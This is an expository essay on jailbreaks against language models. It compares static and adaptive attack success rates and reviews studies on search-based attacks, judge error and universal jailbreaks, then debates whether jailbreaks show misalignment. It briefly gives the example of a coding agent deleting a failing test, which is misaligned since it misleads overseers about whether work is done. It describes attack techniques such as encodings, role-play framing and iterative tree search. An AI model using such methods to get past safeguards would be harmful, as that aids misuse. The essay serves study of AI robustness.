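# What the Gap Between Static and Adaptive Jailbreak Success Says About Alignment Difficulty

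## What jailbreaks are and how resistance to them is tested

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to give help it was trained to refuse, ranging from a defamatory article to instructions for a weapon. The models discussed here are large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Jailbreaks appeared soon after these assistants did, and developers have worked against them ever since. As of 2026, well-known jailbreaks rarely work against the best-defended models, but people who adjust their attack to the way a particular model responds still get through. Researchers disagree about what this implies for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably act as their developers intend.

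### How a model learns to refuse

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes six stages in developing a language model, from collecting data to monitoring the finished product. The two training stages matter most for jailbreaks.

In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text and other material through the model over weeks or months. The model predicts what comes next, and after each error an algorithm slightly adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any kind of text but has no settled habit of helping or refusing. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, depending on how similar passages tend to continue in its training text. But a model trained on much of the internet does learn a fair amount of chemistry,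 among other subjects, because predicting text about chemistry requires it.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on sample answers and use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and an algorithm makes the highly rated kinds more likely. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and to behave well generally. It often includes adversarial training, in which developers create jailbreaks and train the model to handle them properly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the outcome as a game of cat and mouse, because developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it, and attackers keep finding new ones.

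A model that refuses to describe a nerve agent may still be able to describe one, because safety training works on the model's answers. Suppose a model learned the relevant chemistry during pre-training, and the developer now trains it on requests for the agent and rewards refusals. The model can earn the full reward by changing its output when a request resembles the ones in training. This training does not require the model to lose the chemistry, and the developer also rewards it for answering harmless questions about pesticides or medicine that draw on much of the same knowledge.

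The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests companies' models by attacking them, reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it has found jailbreaks that extract forbidden information almost as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards would give it. A jailbreak is only an input and can hardly have supplied that expertise, which suggests that the model already had it. With open-weight models, which anyone can download, AISI reports that basic techniques cheaply remove the refusals altogether.

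Developers can also try to remove the ability itself, either by filtering dangerous material out of the training data or by "unlearning", which is further training meant to suppress a particular body of knowledge. Filtering seems to work better on broad domains than on narrow behaviours, and the effects of current unlearning methods often don't last. A model that lacks the knowledge is also less useful to people with good reasons for asking.

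### The model and the safeguards around it

A chat assistant is usually more than a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, describes GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Such a system may include a filter that screens the user's message before the model receives it, another that screens the answer, and monitors that check the model's written reasoning or internal activity. The company may also look for suspicious patterns across an account's conversations and close the account. The term "safeguards" covers all of these defences, including the refusals the model learned in training. Defence in depth means using layers that are independent enough for the others to hold if one fails.

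Learning about alignment from jailbreak tests requires distinguishing the model's own resistance from the protection added by filters. When an attack fails, the model may have refused, or a filter may have stopped the message before it reached the model. A company could halve the success rate of attacks on its product by improving its filters, without changing the model. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies drew on two years of attacking models for AISI and attributed the recent gains mainly to targeted investment by companies, not to models becoming more capable. That investment includes extra training and separate classifiers, which are programs that flag harmful exchanges with the model.

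### What counts as a successful attack

The usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that a judge decides produced a harmful answer. If 150 attempts yield 75 harmful answers, the rate is 50%. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) use this example in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* to show how imprecise the rate is. Even with perfect judging, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 58%, and common test sets contain only 100 to 500 harmful requests.

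Judging is also imperfect, because the judge is often another language model and researchers share no standard definition of success. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, could not reproduce some published success rates partly for this reason. Some studies count any answer that does not openly refuse, while others require a substantive attempt or an answer that fulfils the harmful purpose. The MLCommons benchmark scores most answers on two scales, one for whether the answer treats the harmful act as acceptable and one for whether it would materially help somebody carry it out. The two scores can differ, since an answer may condemn an act at length and then explain how to do it. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out that the choice of judge affects how good a defence looks as well as how strong an attack looks.

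A single harmful answer may not matter much, because serious projects take many steps. An attacker who needs fifty answers does not want to find a new trick for each one, so testers look for universal jailbreaks, single techniques that work across many harmful requests. Davies contrasts this with the one-off case in which a model says something toxic. Where "many" begins is a matter of convention. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI, 2026) calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

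### Static and adaptive attacks

A static attack is one that the tester chooses before the test and does not change in response to the model's output. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises in light of the model's responses or designs against the system's particular defences. Similarly, a lockmaker might try a new lock with keys that opened earlier locks and find that none works, but a locksmith could still open it by feeling how it gives under each attempt and filing a key to fit.

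Timm and colleagues, who write "dynamic" where others write "adaptive", count an attack as dynamic if it searches iteratively against the target. An attack is still static if a language model rewrites a harmful request once without seeing the target's reply, or if the tester sends a fixed follow-up message after the first answer. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, put more weight on the defence. Their adaptive attacker explicitly changes strategy to counter the defence's design, and uses considerable resources to do so. As is customary in computer security, they assume that the attacker knows how the system works.

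Most adaptive attacks run as a loop. The attacker proposes candidate inputs, scores the model's responses, and revises the promising inputs for the next round. A program or a patient person can do this. Nasr and colleagues tried both, and note that expert humans still routinely outdo the automated methods. Some attackers can inspect the model's weights, while others see only the final text, as an ordinary customer does. Since persistence helps, an adaptive success rate means little unless one also knows how much effort went into it, so AISI reports how long its experts needed to break a system.

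Static tests remain popular because they are cheap and easy to repeat, but a model can pass one in several ways without being hard to jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) observe in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that a company can usually fix a jailbreak once it learns of it, and developers have had time to study the attacks in a test set built from published ones. MLCommons keeps its selection of attacks secret for this reason, though the techniques come from public research and user communities. A model may also have learned to refuse whatever looks like a jailbreak, regardless of the request inside it. Maple and colleagues found that three of the eight systems they tested gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain requests. The explanations they consider include this kind of refusal and genuine robustness.

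The gap is the difference between adaptive and static attack success rates against the same system. If static attacks succeeded 5% of the time and adaptive ones 60%, the gap would be 55 percentage points. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) uses "static-to-adaptive gap" in the same sense, but for prompt injection, where a third party hides instructions in material, such as an email or web page, that the model processes for a user. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. The "Resilience Gap" in the MLCommons benchmark is a different quantity. It is the share of safe answers to plain requests minus the share when known jailbreak techniques disguise the same requests. All the attacks in that calculation are static, so a system could have a small Resilience Gap and still be jailbroken quickly by an adaptive attacker.

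### Misuse, misalignment and robustness

Misuse is harm that a person causes with an AI system's help, such as when a criminal has a chatbot write ransomware. It does not always require a jailbreak. *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay co-written by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, gives the example of a persuasive email that would serve a marketer and a fraudster equally well. The model that writes the email has no access to the linked web page, which could reveal the fraud.

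An AI system is misaligned when it acts on aims or rules its developers did not intend. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair a program, and the agent deletes the test the program was failing. If training taught the agent to make tests pass by any means, it is misaligned in a small way, even though no one involved was malicious.

Adversarial robustness is how well a system keeps behaving as intended when someone chooses inputs to make it fail. An image classifier lacks it if changing a few pixels, in a way people can't see, makes it label a bus as an ostrich, but this mistake wouldn't suggest that the classifier had acquired bad aims.

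A successful jailbreak is clearly a failure of robustness, and if the user then does harm with the answer, it is also misuse. People disagree about whether it is also evidence of misalignment.

### Why a chat assistant might say something about alignment difficulty

Alignment difficulty is how hard it is to make AI systems reliably act as intended, including systems far more capable than the present ones. Researchers cannot test systems that do not exist yet, but they can check how well current training instils a simple rule in current models. The rule against helping people cause serious harm seems a favourable case, and *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the reasons. The rule is easy to state, human writing is full of it, and companies reinforce it heavily and have strong commercial motives to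 get it right. The training signal is also clear, since no rater marks a recipe for a nerve agent as a good answer. If capable models adopt simple human values without much trouble, this value should be among the first. It is less obvious that failures which appear only when someone is trying to cause them are good evidence of how a system will act when nobody is.

The two main readings of the gap disagree on this point. On the separate-problem reading, known jailbreaks work less often because of real progress in getting models to behave as intended, and the remaining problem is a distinct one, adversarial robustness, which image classifiers also have. Layered safeguards can reduce the risk of misuse from that problem to a tolerable level.

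On the shallow-patch reading, safety training has suppressed the failures developers already knew about without teaching the model the rule they intended. Adaptive attacks succeed because they find inputs on which the model's learned behaviour departs from that rule.

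## How large the gap is and what it counts

Published measurements of the gap range from about five percentage points to more than ninety. Researchers test different models and defences, but they also give attackers different budgets and count successes differently. The differences in budget and counting probably explain much of the spread.

### One list of requests, four kinds of attack

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, ran fixed and adaptive attacks on the same models with the same harmful requests, which is the most direct way to measure the gap. The study, from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I), used 7,826 requests in ten categories, from child exploitation and malware to copyright infringement and financial advice. It tested three models from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude (Opus 4.8, Fable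 5 and the newer Fable 5.1). The attacker had ordinary customer access and saw only the models' text responses.

The fixed attacks disguised each request in six ways, such as encoding it, framing it as role-play or splitting it into pieces. The main adaptive attack was a tree search. An uncensored open-weight model wrote several versions of a request and sent them to the target, and a scorer rated the responses. The attacker then dropped the weakest versions and built new ones from the rest, for up to three rounds. Franco also tried iterative refinement, in which the attacker rewrites a prompt after each refusal, and one-shot persuasion, in which it rewrites the request once without seeing a response, for example by adding an appeal to authority.

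During the attacks, a quick scorer flagged possible successes. Five judge models from five companies then evaluated each flagged answer, and Franco counted a jailbreak only when at least four classified the answer as harmful.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Iterative refinement (part of the list only) | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
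| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The gap between fixed disguises and tree search is 8.4 percentage points for Opus 4.8 and 5.0 for Fable 5. It looks much larger as a ratio, since tree search succeeded 50 times as often on Opus 4.8 and about 139 times as often on Fable 5. Fable 5 has the smaller gap but the larger ratio because the success rate of fixed disguises against it is so close to zero.

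The size of the gap also depends on whether persuasion counts as static or adaptive. Franco groups it with the adaptive attacks, but it is static by the definition Timm and colleagues use, because the attacker never sees the target's reply. If it is counted as static, the best static attack on Opus 4.8 succeeds 3.00% of the time, and the gap shrinks to 5.5 points for Opus 4.8 and 1.1 points for Fable 5.1. A gap that is small because the static attack works almost as well as the adaptive one is not a sign of robustness.

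Fable 5.1 resisted both attacks that Franco ran against it less well than Fable 5 had. But Franco tested it some months later with a different attacker model and, for the tree search, a different scorer, so the results are not directly comparable. A stronger attacker would raise the success rate even if the target had not changed. It would be unlikely to lower the rate, yet on child-safety requests the tree search's success rate fell from 10.2% on Fable 5 to 5.5% on Fable 5.1. Franco considers the direction of the overall change defensible but its size uncertain. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, but Franco has not done that.

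### Attackers who may spend freely

Franco's attacker used little computing power and the same method on every model. By contrast, Nasr and colleagues tailored their attacks to twelve published defences. For each defence, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work, tuned it, and gave it plenty of computing power. Most of the defences' inventors had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

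In a standard test of AI agents, MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to resist instructions hidden in the material it processes, let through 2% of static attacks and 96% of adaptive ones. For two defences that rely on careful prompting, the attack success rate in the same test rose from as low as 1% to above 95%. PIGuard held up best among the filters, but adaptive attacks still succeeded against it 71% of the time.

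An "adaptive" attack may adjust to the system's responses, use knowledge of how the defence works, or both. MELON, a defence against hidden instructions, runs the model a second time with a dummy task and compares the actions from the two runs. An attack that adjusted to the system's responses without knowledge of MELON's design succeeded 76% of the time. The rate rose to 95% when the attacker also knew the design.

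These results are weaker evidence about jailbreaks of commercial assistants than the headline suggests. Ten of the twelve defences mainly address prompt injection. The two that mainly address jailbreaks did just as badly. Attack success reached 98% against RPO, an optimised protective prompt, and 100% against Circuit Breakers, a form of training against generated attacks. But Nasr and colleagues tested each defence largely by itself, and a company would combine it with others, although they report that their attacks also got past several filters in combination. In the attacks on filters, the attacker could see the filter's confidence score, which a customer normally can't.

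The bigger difference from the AI4I study is the research question. Nasr and colleagues tested whether a defence can be broken at all, and deliberately did not limit the attacker's resources. Franco measured how often a small automated search succeeds. The 96% rate in the first study and the 5% rate in the second therefore measure different things, and the lower rate does not show that commercial models have closed most of the gap.

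Nasr and colleagues also compared people with automated search in an online contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the contestants collectively broke every one, while the automated search broke 69%. Several hundred people have many more chances than one attacker, so the contest doesn't show that a typical contestant beats the program. Still, the result supports the warning in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) that tests with today's automated attacks overestimate how robust language models are. Franco's adaptive rates probably underestimate what a skilled person could achieve.

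### Hours and dollars

Researchers can measure an attacker's effort in hours or in money. AISI timed its experts as they searched for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two leading systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. For the first system, the experts needed 10 minutes and used a vulnerability that was already public. For the second, they needed more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long, and had to invent a new jailbreak.

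Once found, the two jailbreaks performed similarly. A test that recorded only the final success rate would have shown almost no progress between the systems, and a test that used only public jailbreaks might have shown the second system to be safe. The hours needed to find each jailbreak show that the second system was harder to break but not safe. This evidence is limited because it comes from two systems in one of the most heavily defended areas, and AISI saw much slower progress for other systems and kinds of request. A novice would presumably have needed far longer than AISI's experts did. AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

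FAR.AI's leaderboard gives the cost in dollars and makes static and adaptive attacks harder to distinguish. Timm and colleagues built their attacks from 67 components, including fictional framings, false appeals to authority, encodings and scripted follow-up messages. These can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer, someone who attacks systems to test them, assembled another 500 by hand. Trials on a few requests eliminated most combinations before the full test of 360 requests about weapons and cyberattacks.

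In July 2026 the random set contained 63 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The hand-made set was half the size but contained 385 for Grok 4.5 and 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither set contained any for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm and colleagues estimate that finding one by random search costs about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) puts the likely cost for the two stronger models above $14,000, if random search can find one at all.

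Each of these attacks is static, since its wording does not depend on the target's replies. But someone who runs a thousand of them and keeps the few that work is using the target's replies to choose the attack. The red-teamer likewise did not tailor the 500 combinations to any of the models, but drew on experience of what tends to work. With so many combinations available, picking from a list differs from searching only in degree.

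A "known jailbreak" can be either a published prompt or the mechanism behind it. Companies patch prompts that circulate widely, so for the leaderboard Timm and colleagues usually took the mechanism behind a public jailbreak and wrote a new prompt that used it. A model could block every published prompt and still fail against new prompts like these. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood them too, at least in this sample. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not, so the claim that static attacks rarely work is false for them.

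For those two models, the hand-made attacks mostly did better where the random ones had done well. Across the ten pairings of model and domain, the two sets of success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93. A low-effort static test can therefore be a good guide to where a skilled attacker will get in, but only if it finds something, and it found nothing on the two stronger models.

### How much comes from trying more often

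Unlike a static attacker, an adaptive one can improve its prompts, and it usually gets more tries. Only the first advantage comes from adaptation, so a fair measure of the gap should separate the two.

Franco counts fixed and adaptive attacks somewhat differently. The tree search counts as one attempt per request, however many prompts it sends, while each of the six disguises counts as a separate attempt. The six disguises together broke at most 1.0% of the requests on Opus 4.8 and 0.2% on Fable 5, assuming every success fell on a different request. These rates are still far below the tree search's 8.52% and 5.02%.

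The tree search also had more than six tries. If each try succeeds with probability p, all of k independent tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A fixed disguise succeeded on Opus 4.8 with probability p = 0.0017, so an attacker would need about k = 52 independent fixed attempts per request to match the tree search's success rate of 0.0852. For Fable 5, which had the lower static rate, the number is about 142.

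The tree search needed fewer attempts, at most 24 per request. Franco let each prompt branch into three and kept at most four after each pruning, which allows 3 prompts in the first round, 9 in the second and 12 in the third when starting from a single root. According to the formula, 24 fixed attempts would break about 4.0% of requests on Opus 4.8 and 0.9% on Fable 5. So the extra tries could account for almost half of the tree search's success on Opus 4.8 but only about a sixth of it on Fable 5, and the rest has to come from better prompts.

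This calculation assumes that the tries are independent and that all requests are equally easy to jailbreak, but real requests differ. If a few are easy and most never succeed, the attacker needs more than 52 or 142 tries to match the search, and in an extreme case no number would be enough. The estimate for Fable 5 is also noisy because it is based on 17 successes in nearly 47,000 attempts. Sampling error alone could put the number anywhere from about 90 to 245 tries.

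An adaptive attack can produce better prompts without learning from the target. Slightly more than half of the tree search's successes against Fable 5 came at the first step. In the usual form of this attack, the attacker writes its opening prompts before the target has replied. If this search worked the same way, those successes owe more to a framing written for the particular request than to feedback. Fixed templates lack both, so Franco's comparison partly measures the difference between generic and tailored attacks.

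In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li controlled for more of the differences by keeping the same 21 scenarios, attacking models, defending models and scoring, and changing only how many rounds counted. In the scenarios, AI agents face hidden instructions as well as manipulative users. The attack success rate rose from 0–1% when only the attacker's first message counted to 8.3–19.0% over 15 rounds of adaptation.

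That result may come partly or entirely from repeated attempts, because the defenders had no memory and each round was a new attempt. By the formula, a message that succeeded 0.6% of the time would reach 8.6% over 15 independent repeats, and one that succeeded 1.4% of the time would reach 19.1%. The measured first-round rates are close to these single-message rates, and they come from too few runs to tell 0.6% from 1%. The attackers may well have improved from round to round. The published totals do not show this, but a comparison with 15 fresh opening messages would show whether they did.

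Repeating a request without a jailbreak can be surprisingly effective on older models. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, an open-weight model from 2023, 50 times each, with its output set to be very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. In an earlier evaluation, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88% on the same model, also with roughly 50 tries but with a slightly different judge. Some of the supposedly harmful requests were innocuous, such as one for tips on using dating apps, which made a high success rate easier to reach.

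Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) got a similar result at an ordinary level of randomness in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. When the same Llama 2 model replied once to each of 50 plain requests, it gave no harmful answers. When it replied 100 times to each, a fairly strict judge model found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. The researchers' informal reading of the replies put the share at about 42%. They point out that a single refusal may mean only that the harmful answer has become unlikely.

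Changing the number of tries each attack gets can reverse their ranking. Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack that sets the request inside layered fiction with one that repeatedly rewrites it. Under the original settings, the fiction attack had one try and succeeded on 32% of requests, while the rewriting attack had up to 25 and succeeded on 64%. With at most five tries each, the fiction attack succeeded on 66% and the rewriting attack on 16%. The change also left the rewriting attack with fewer starting points, so the number of tries doesn't fully explain the reversal.

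Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports the best of many tries also repeat the plain request the same number of times. This comparison matters a good deal for the best-defended models in 2026, and the results from Llama 2 cannot replace it. If a model refuses the same request almost identically every time, repeating the request would help an attacker little, and the gap between static and adaptive success would reflect the quality of the attacker's prompts.

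### Who decides that an answer is harmful

The choice of judge can change a success rate more than the choice of attack. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models and scored the results in three ways. For an attack that translated requests into languages rare in training data, a judge that only searched for refusal phrases counted 144 successes in 150 cases (96.0%). A language-model judge that also checked whether the answer was specific and convincing counted 4 (2.7%). The translation attack ranked first of the eight under the refusal-phrase judge and last under the language-model judge.

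The researchers found the reason by reading 50 final responses from one of the models. Of these, 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing or helping. No single judge was always the strictest. A third judge, a classifier trained on human preferences, gave the layered-fiction attack a 0% success rate, while the language-model judge gave it 37.3%.

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for how a judge's mistakes distort a success rate. Let a be the true rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected measured rate is

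t·a + f·(1 − a).

When the true rate is near zero, the measured rate depends almost entirely on f, the share of refusals the judge wrongly flags as successes. If no attack succeeded, a judge that wrongly flagged 1% of refusals would still produce a measured rate of 1%. Franco's static rates of 0.17% and 0.04% therefore can't include many false alarms, though the judges may have missed some successful attacks.

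The formula also shows that the MLCommons benchmark's results are inconsistent with the measured error rates of its judge. Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight models with 264 requests and found that unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% under known jailbreak techniques. When they checked the judge against human labels, it passed 16.4% of the unsafe answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. A judge with that false-alarm rate would flag about 37.9% of answers even from a perfectly safe model, about twice the benchmark's 18.65%. The error rates from the human-labelled sample evidently do not carry over to the whole benchmark, perhaps because the sample contained more hard cases. Maple and colleagues warn against reading the percentages as precise and prefer to grade models relative to one another.

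This uncertainty also affects the three systems that did better under attack than on plain requests (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6). They may have recognised the jailbreaks, but they may also have failed to decode the disguised requests, or the judge may have failed to decode their answers. The data do not show which explanation is right, and only the first is about safety. Encodings and similar surface tricks produced unsafe answers 12–15% of the time, compared with 35.7% for role-play and templates. The lower rate could mean either that models refused the requests or that they did not understand them. A model too weak to follow an attack can therefore have a low static rate and look safer than it is, although this is an unlikely explanation for models as capable as Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.

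Adaptive attacks also give the judge more chances to raise a false alarm, because each extra response is another chance for error. Timm and colleagues measured a false-alarm rate of 2.3% for their judge. If its errors were independent, a judge with that rate scoring 24 harmless responses would flag at least one of them 43% of the time. An attack that searches for high scores also tends to find responses that the judge wrongly scores as high, so Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand.

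Franco's panel of five judges is meant to prevent this inflation, but the measured success rate depends heavily on how many of them must agree. For tree search and persuasion together, the success rate against Opus 4.8 is 10.4% if one judge's vote is enough and 1.4% if all five must agree. Against Fable 5, the rates are 4.5% and 0.8%. The most lenient judge called 66.5% of the flagged answers harmful, and the strictest called 20.0% harmful. Fable 5 is the most robust of the three models at every threshold, but the order of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 depends on how many votes a jailbreak needs. The panel saw only answers the quick scorer had flagged, so it could remove false alarms but not recover successes the scorer had missed.

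Attacks that work on a good many requests may still exist for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, even though FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either. Timm and colleagues found that their judge missed 23.6% of real successes. If those misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to score above the 75% that counts as universal. The spread can't be quite that even, since hundreds of attacks on Grok 4.5 passed the threshold.

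### Requests that get no answer

Fable 5 returned an empty response to 44% of Franco's tree-search and persuasion attempts. The figure was 9% for Opus 4.8 and 24% for Fable 5.1. Empty responses can't be harmful, so they lower the success rate.

Among attempts that drew an answer, tree search succeeded 10.1% of the time on Opus 4.8, 9.7% on Fable 5 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1, so most of Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 disappears. Its advantage remains for persuasion, which succeeded 3.1% of the time on Opus 4.8, 0.7% on Fable 5 and 9.5% on Fable 5.1. Franco concludes that the models differ much more in how they respond to a persuasive framing than in how well they resist search.

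The original figures are the relevant ones for misuse, because someone who wants a recipe gets nothing from an empty response. The answered-only figures are more informative about how the model behaves when it does answer, but they are subject to selection bias, since the requests Fable 5 answered may differ from those it didn't. An outside attacker can't tell whether a filter caused the empty responses. If one did, part of Fable 5's apparent robustness to search comes from the safeguards around the model and is little evidence of what its safety training achieved.

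### Averages and worst cases

An attack's success rate can depend heavily on its settings. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested an attack that teaches the model a private code and then asks the harmful question in it. They tried 36 settings with 100 requests on Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model. The average setting succeeded on 15.9% of requests and the best on 81%, and every request succeeded under at least one setting. On the more resistant Llama-3.1-8B, the average setting succeeded on 2.7% of requests and the best on 17%, and 43% of requests succeeded under at least one setting.

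All three numbers describe the same attack on the same model. A tester who picked one setting at random would on average report 2.7% for Llama-3.1-8B, while an attacker who tried every setting would break 43% of the requests without adapting the attack. Comparing the static average with the best result a search can find therefore exaggerates the gap. In Franco's study the exaggeration is limited, because the six disguises together broke no more than 1.0% of requests on Opus 4.8. That limit applies only to the versions Franco ran, and other settings of the same disguises might have broken more.

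Averaging over different kinds of request hides even more variation. For tree search and persuasion combined, Opus 4.8 had an attack success rate of 5.8% overall but 26.7% on phishing and ransomware. Fable 5 had 2.7% overall and 21.7% on misinformation, and Fable 5.1 had 8.2% overall and 45.6% on psychological manipulation. The highest figure will be partly luck, because there are 55 subcategories and some contain only a few dozen requests. But luck can hardly explain how much the weak spots differ between models. Both Fable models had a rate of zero on exploit development, where Opus 4.8 had 21.9%.

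Jain and colleagues found the same unevenness in agents. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar average attack success rates, 8.3% and 11.1%, but in one scenario attacks succeeded 60% of the time on Opus 4.6 and only 7% on GPT-5.4. There were so few runs that the margin of error is wide, from 36% to 80% for Opus 4.6, but even the low end is well above that model's average. Opus 4.6 therefore has a weakness that doesn't show in the average, and an attacker who knows about it can ignore the other twenty scenarios.

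Some of the unevenness comes from developers' policies rather than robustness. Schwinn and colleagues point out that developers disagree about what a model should refuse. Some, for example, do not train their models to withhold copyrighted text, so those models may reproduce it on request. A benchmark that includes copyright then counts this as a successful attack, even though the model was never trained to refuse. Franco's list includes copyright as well as legal, medical and financial advice, where developers' policies also vary. Schwinn and colleagues recommend measuring each kind of harm separately, which would prevent a permissive policy on song lyrics from affecting a model's score on nerve agents.

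## The argument that a jailbreak is a user's success, not an alignment failure

AISI's experts have found a universal jailbreak for every system they have tested. The AI researcher Quintin Pope argued in 2023, in *AI is centralizing by default; let's not make it worse*, that jailbreaks don't show that models are hard to control. He describes jailbreaking as a game in which developers and users take turns. A developer trains a model never to insult people, for example, and users who want insults write prompts that produce them. The developer then trains the model against those prompts, and the users write new ones. Pope says the model typically behaves as the last person to work on it wanted. He compares concluding from this that AI is inherently hard to control to watching a ping-pong match and concluding that the balls inherently tend to reverse direction when hit.

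Pope's point is one step in a longer argument for the separate-problem reading. Assembled from several writers, it runs as follows:

1. When a jailbreak succeeds, a person is steering the model. The model is doing what that person wants and is not pursuing an aim of its own.
2. The purpose of safety training is to make a model behave well for people who are not trying to break it. A determined attacker can get past the training without showing that it failed at this.
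3. An agent with good values can do harm when someone deceives it, so a harmful answer is weak evidence of bad values.
4. Image classifiers, which have no values at all, also fail on inputs that someone has chosen to fool them. The cause is therefore probably something general about machine learning.
5. So a successful jailbreak shows a lack of adversarial robustness, and is little evidence about whether the developer gave the model the intended aims.

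### Taking turns at control

Pope lists three ways to control an AI system: training it, intervening directly in its internal workings, and prompting it. People usually influence one another by prompting in the broad sense, through offers, threats and arguments. Prompting works better on AI because the person writing the prompt controls everything the model receives and can try many versions without revealing this to the model. On this view, a jailbreak is an example of successful control. Pope and Nora Belrose wrote in a joint essay that jailbreaks "are themselves an AI control method". *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment* (Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) formalises the idea by treating attack design and safety training as parts of one optimisation problem.

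In a comment on Byrnes (2023), *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, the AI researcher Sam Marks quoted Belrose and Pope's line and disputed it. Marks gives the example of a developer who wants a model never to produce racist text, whatever the input. If a little adversarial pressure is enough to produce some, Marks accepts that the attacker has succeeded at alignment but argues that the developer has failed at it. Marks attributes this partly to tendencies that models retain from pre-training, such as continuing a text the way a web page plausibly would, and considers removing the unwanted ones part of alignment.

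Suppose a burglar quiets a guard dog with a steak. The burglar has controlled the dog, but the owner paid a trainer to teach it to refuse food from strangers, and the training didn't work. Pope's description of the burglar's success and Marks's description of the owner's failure are both accurate, but alignment difficulty concerns the owner's problem. A ping-pong player doesn't need the ball to keep its direction after the opponent hits it, whereas a developer does need a model to keep following a rule after a user types something.

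Pope's description also fits the models of 2026 less well than those of 2023. If the most recent attempt at control usually won, most jailbreaks would work, because the user's prompt always comes after the developer's training. In Franco's tests, fixed disguises succeeded on Opus 4.8 only 0.17% of the time. Training now usually prevails over a later prompt, which supports the claim that developers have made progress, but the order of the attempts therefore cannot explain why some prompts still work.

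Another commenter, Noosphere89, defended Belrose and Pope by arguing that a human has to carry out the jailbreak, so humans still control the model. This is a reasonable answer to the fear that AI systems will escape human control, since a model that complies with whoever is typing shows no sign of a persistent aim of its own. But Marks worried mainly about systems much smarter than any human that behave well in the laboratory and then operate in the world, where people can't easily monitor them. Marks, too, was very optimistic about language models that aren't much smarter than people.

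### Whose wishes count

Much of this disagreement comes from the word "aligned". On the podcast AXRP (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined an intent-aligned system as one that is trying to do what you want it to do. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) similarly describes an aligned system as one that tries to do what its "designers/users" want. Grouping designers and users together causes no problem when they want the same thing, but in a jailbreak they want different things.

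A definition of alignment can also require either good intentions or good results, and it can cover ordinary inputs or all inputs. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) calls a model "adversarially aligned" if it stays aligned even when a user constructs the worst possible input.

| An aligned model... | Is a successful jailbreak an alignment failure? |
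|---|---|
| tries to do what its user wants | No |
| tries to do what its developer wants | Yes, unless the attacker deceived the model |
| does what its developer wants in ordinary use | No |
| does what its developer wants on every input | Yes |

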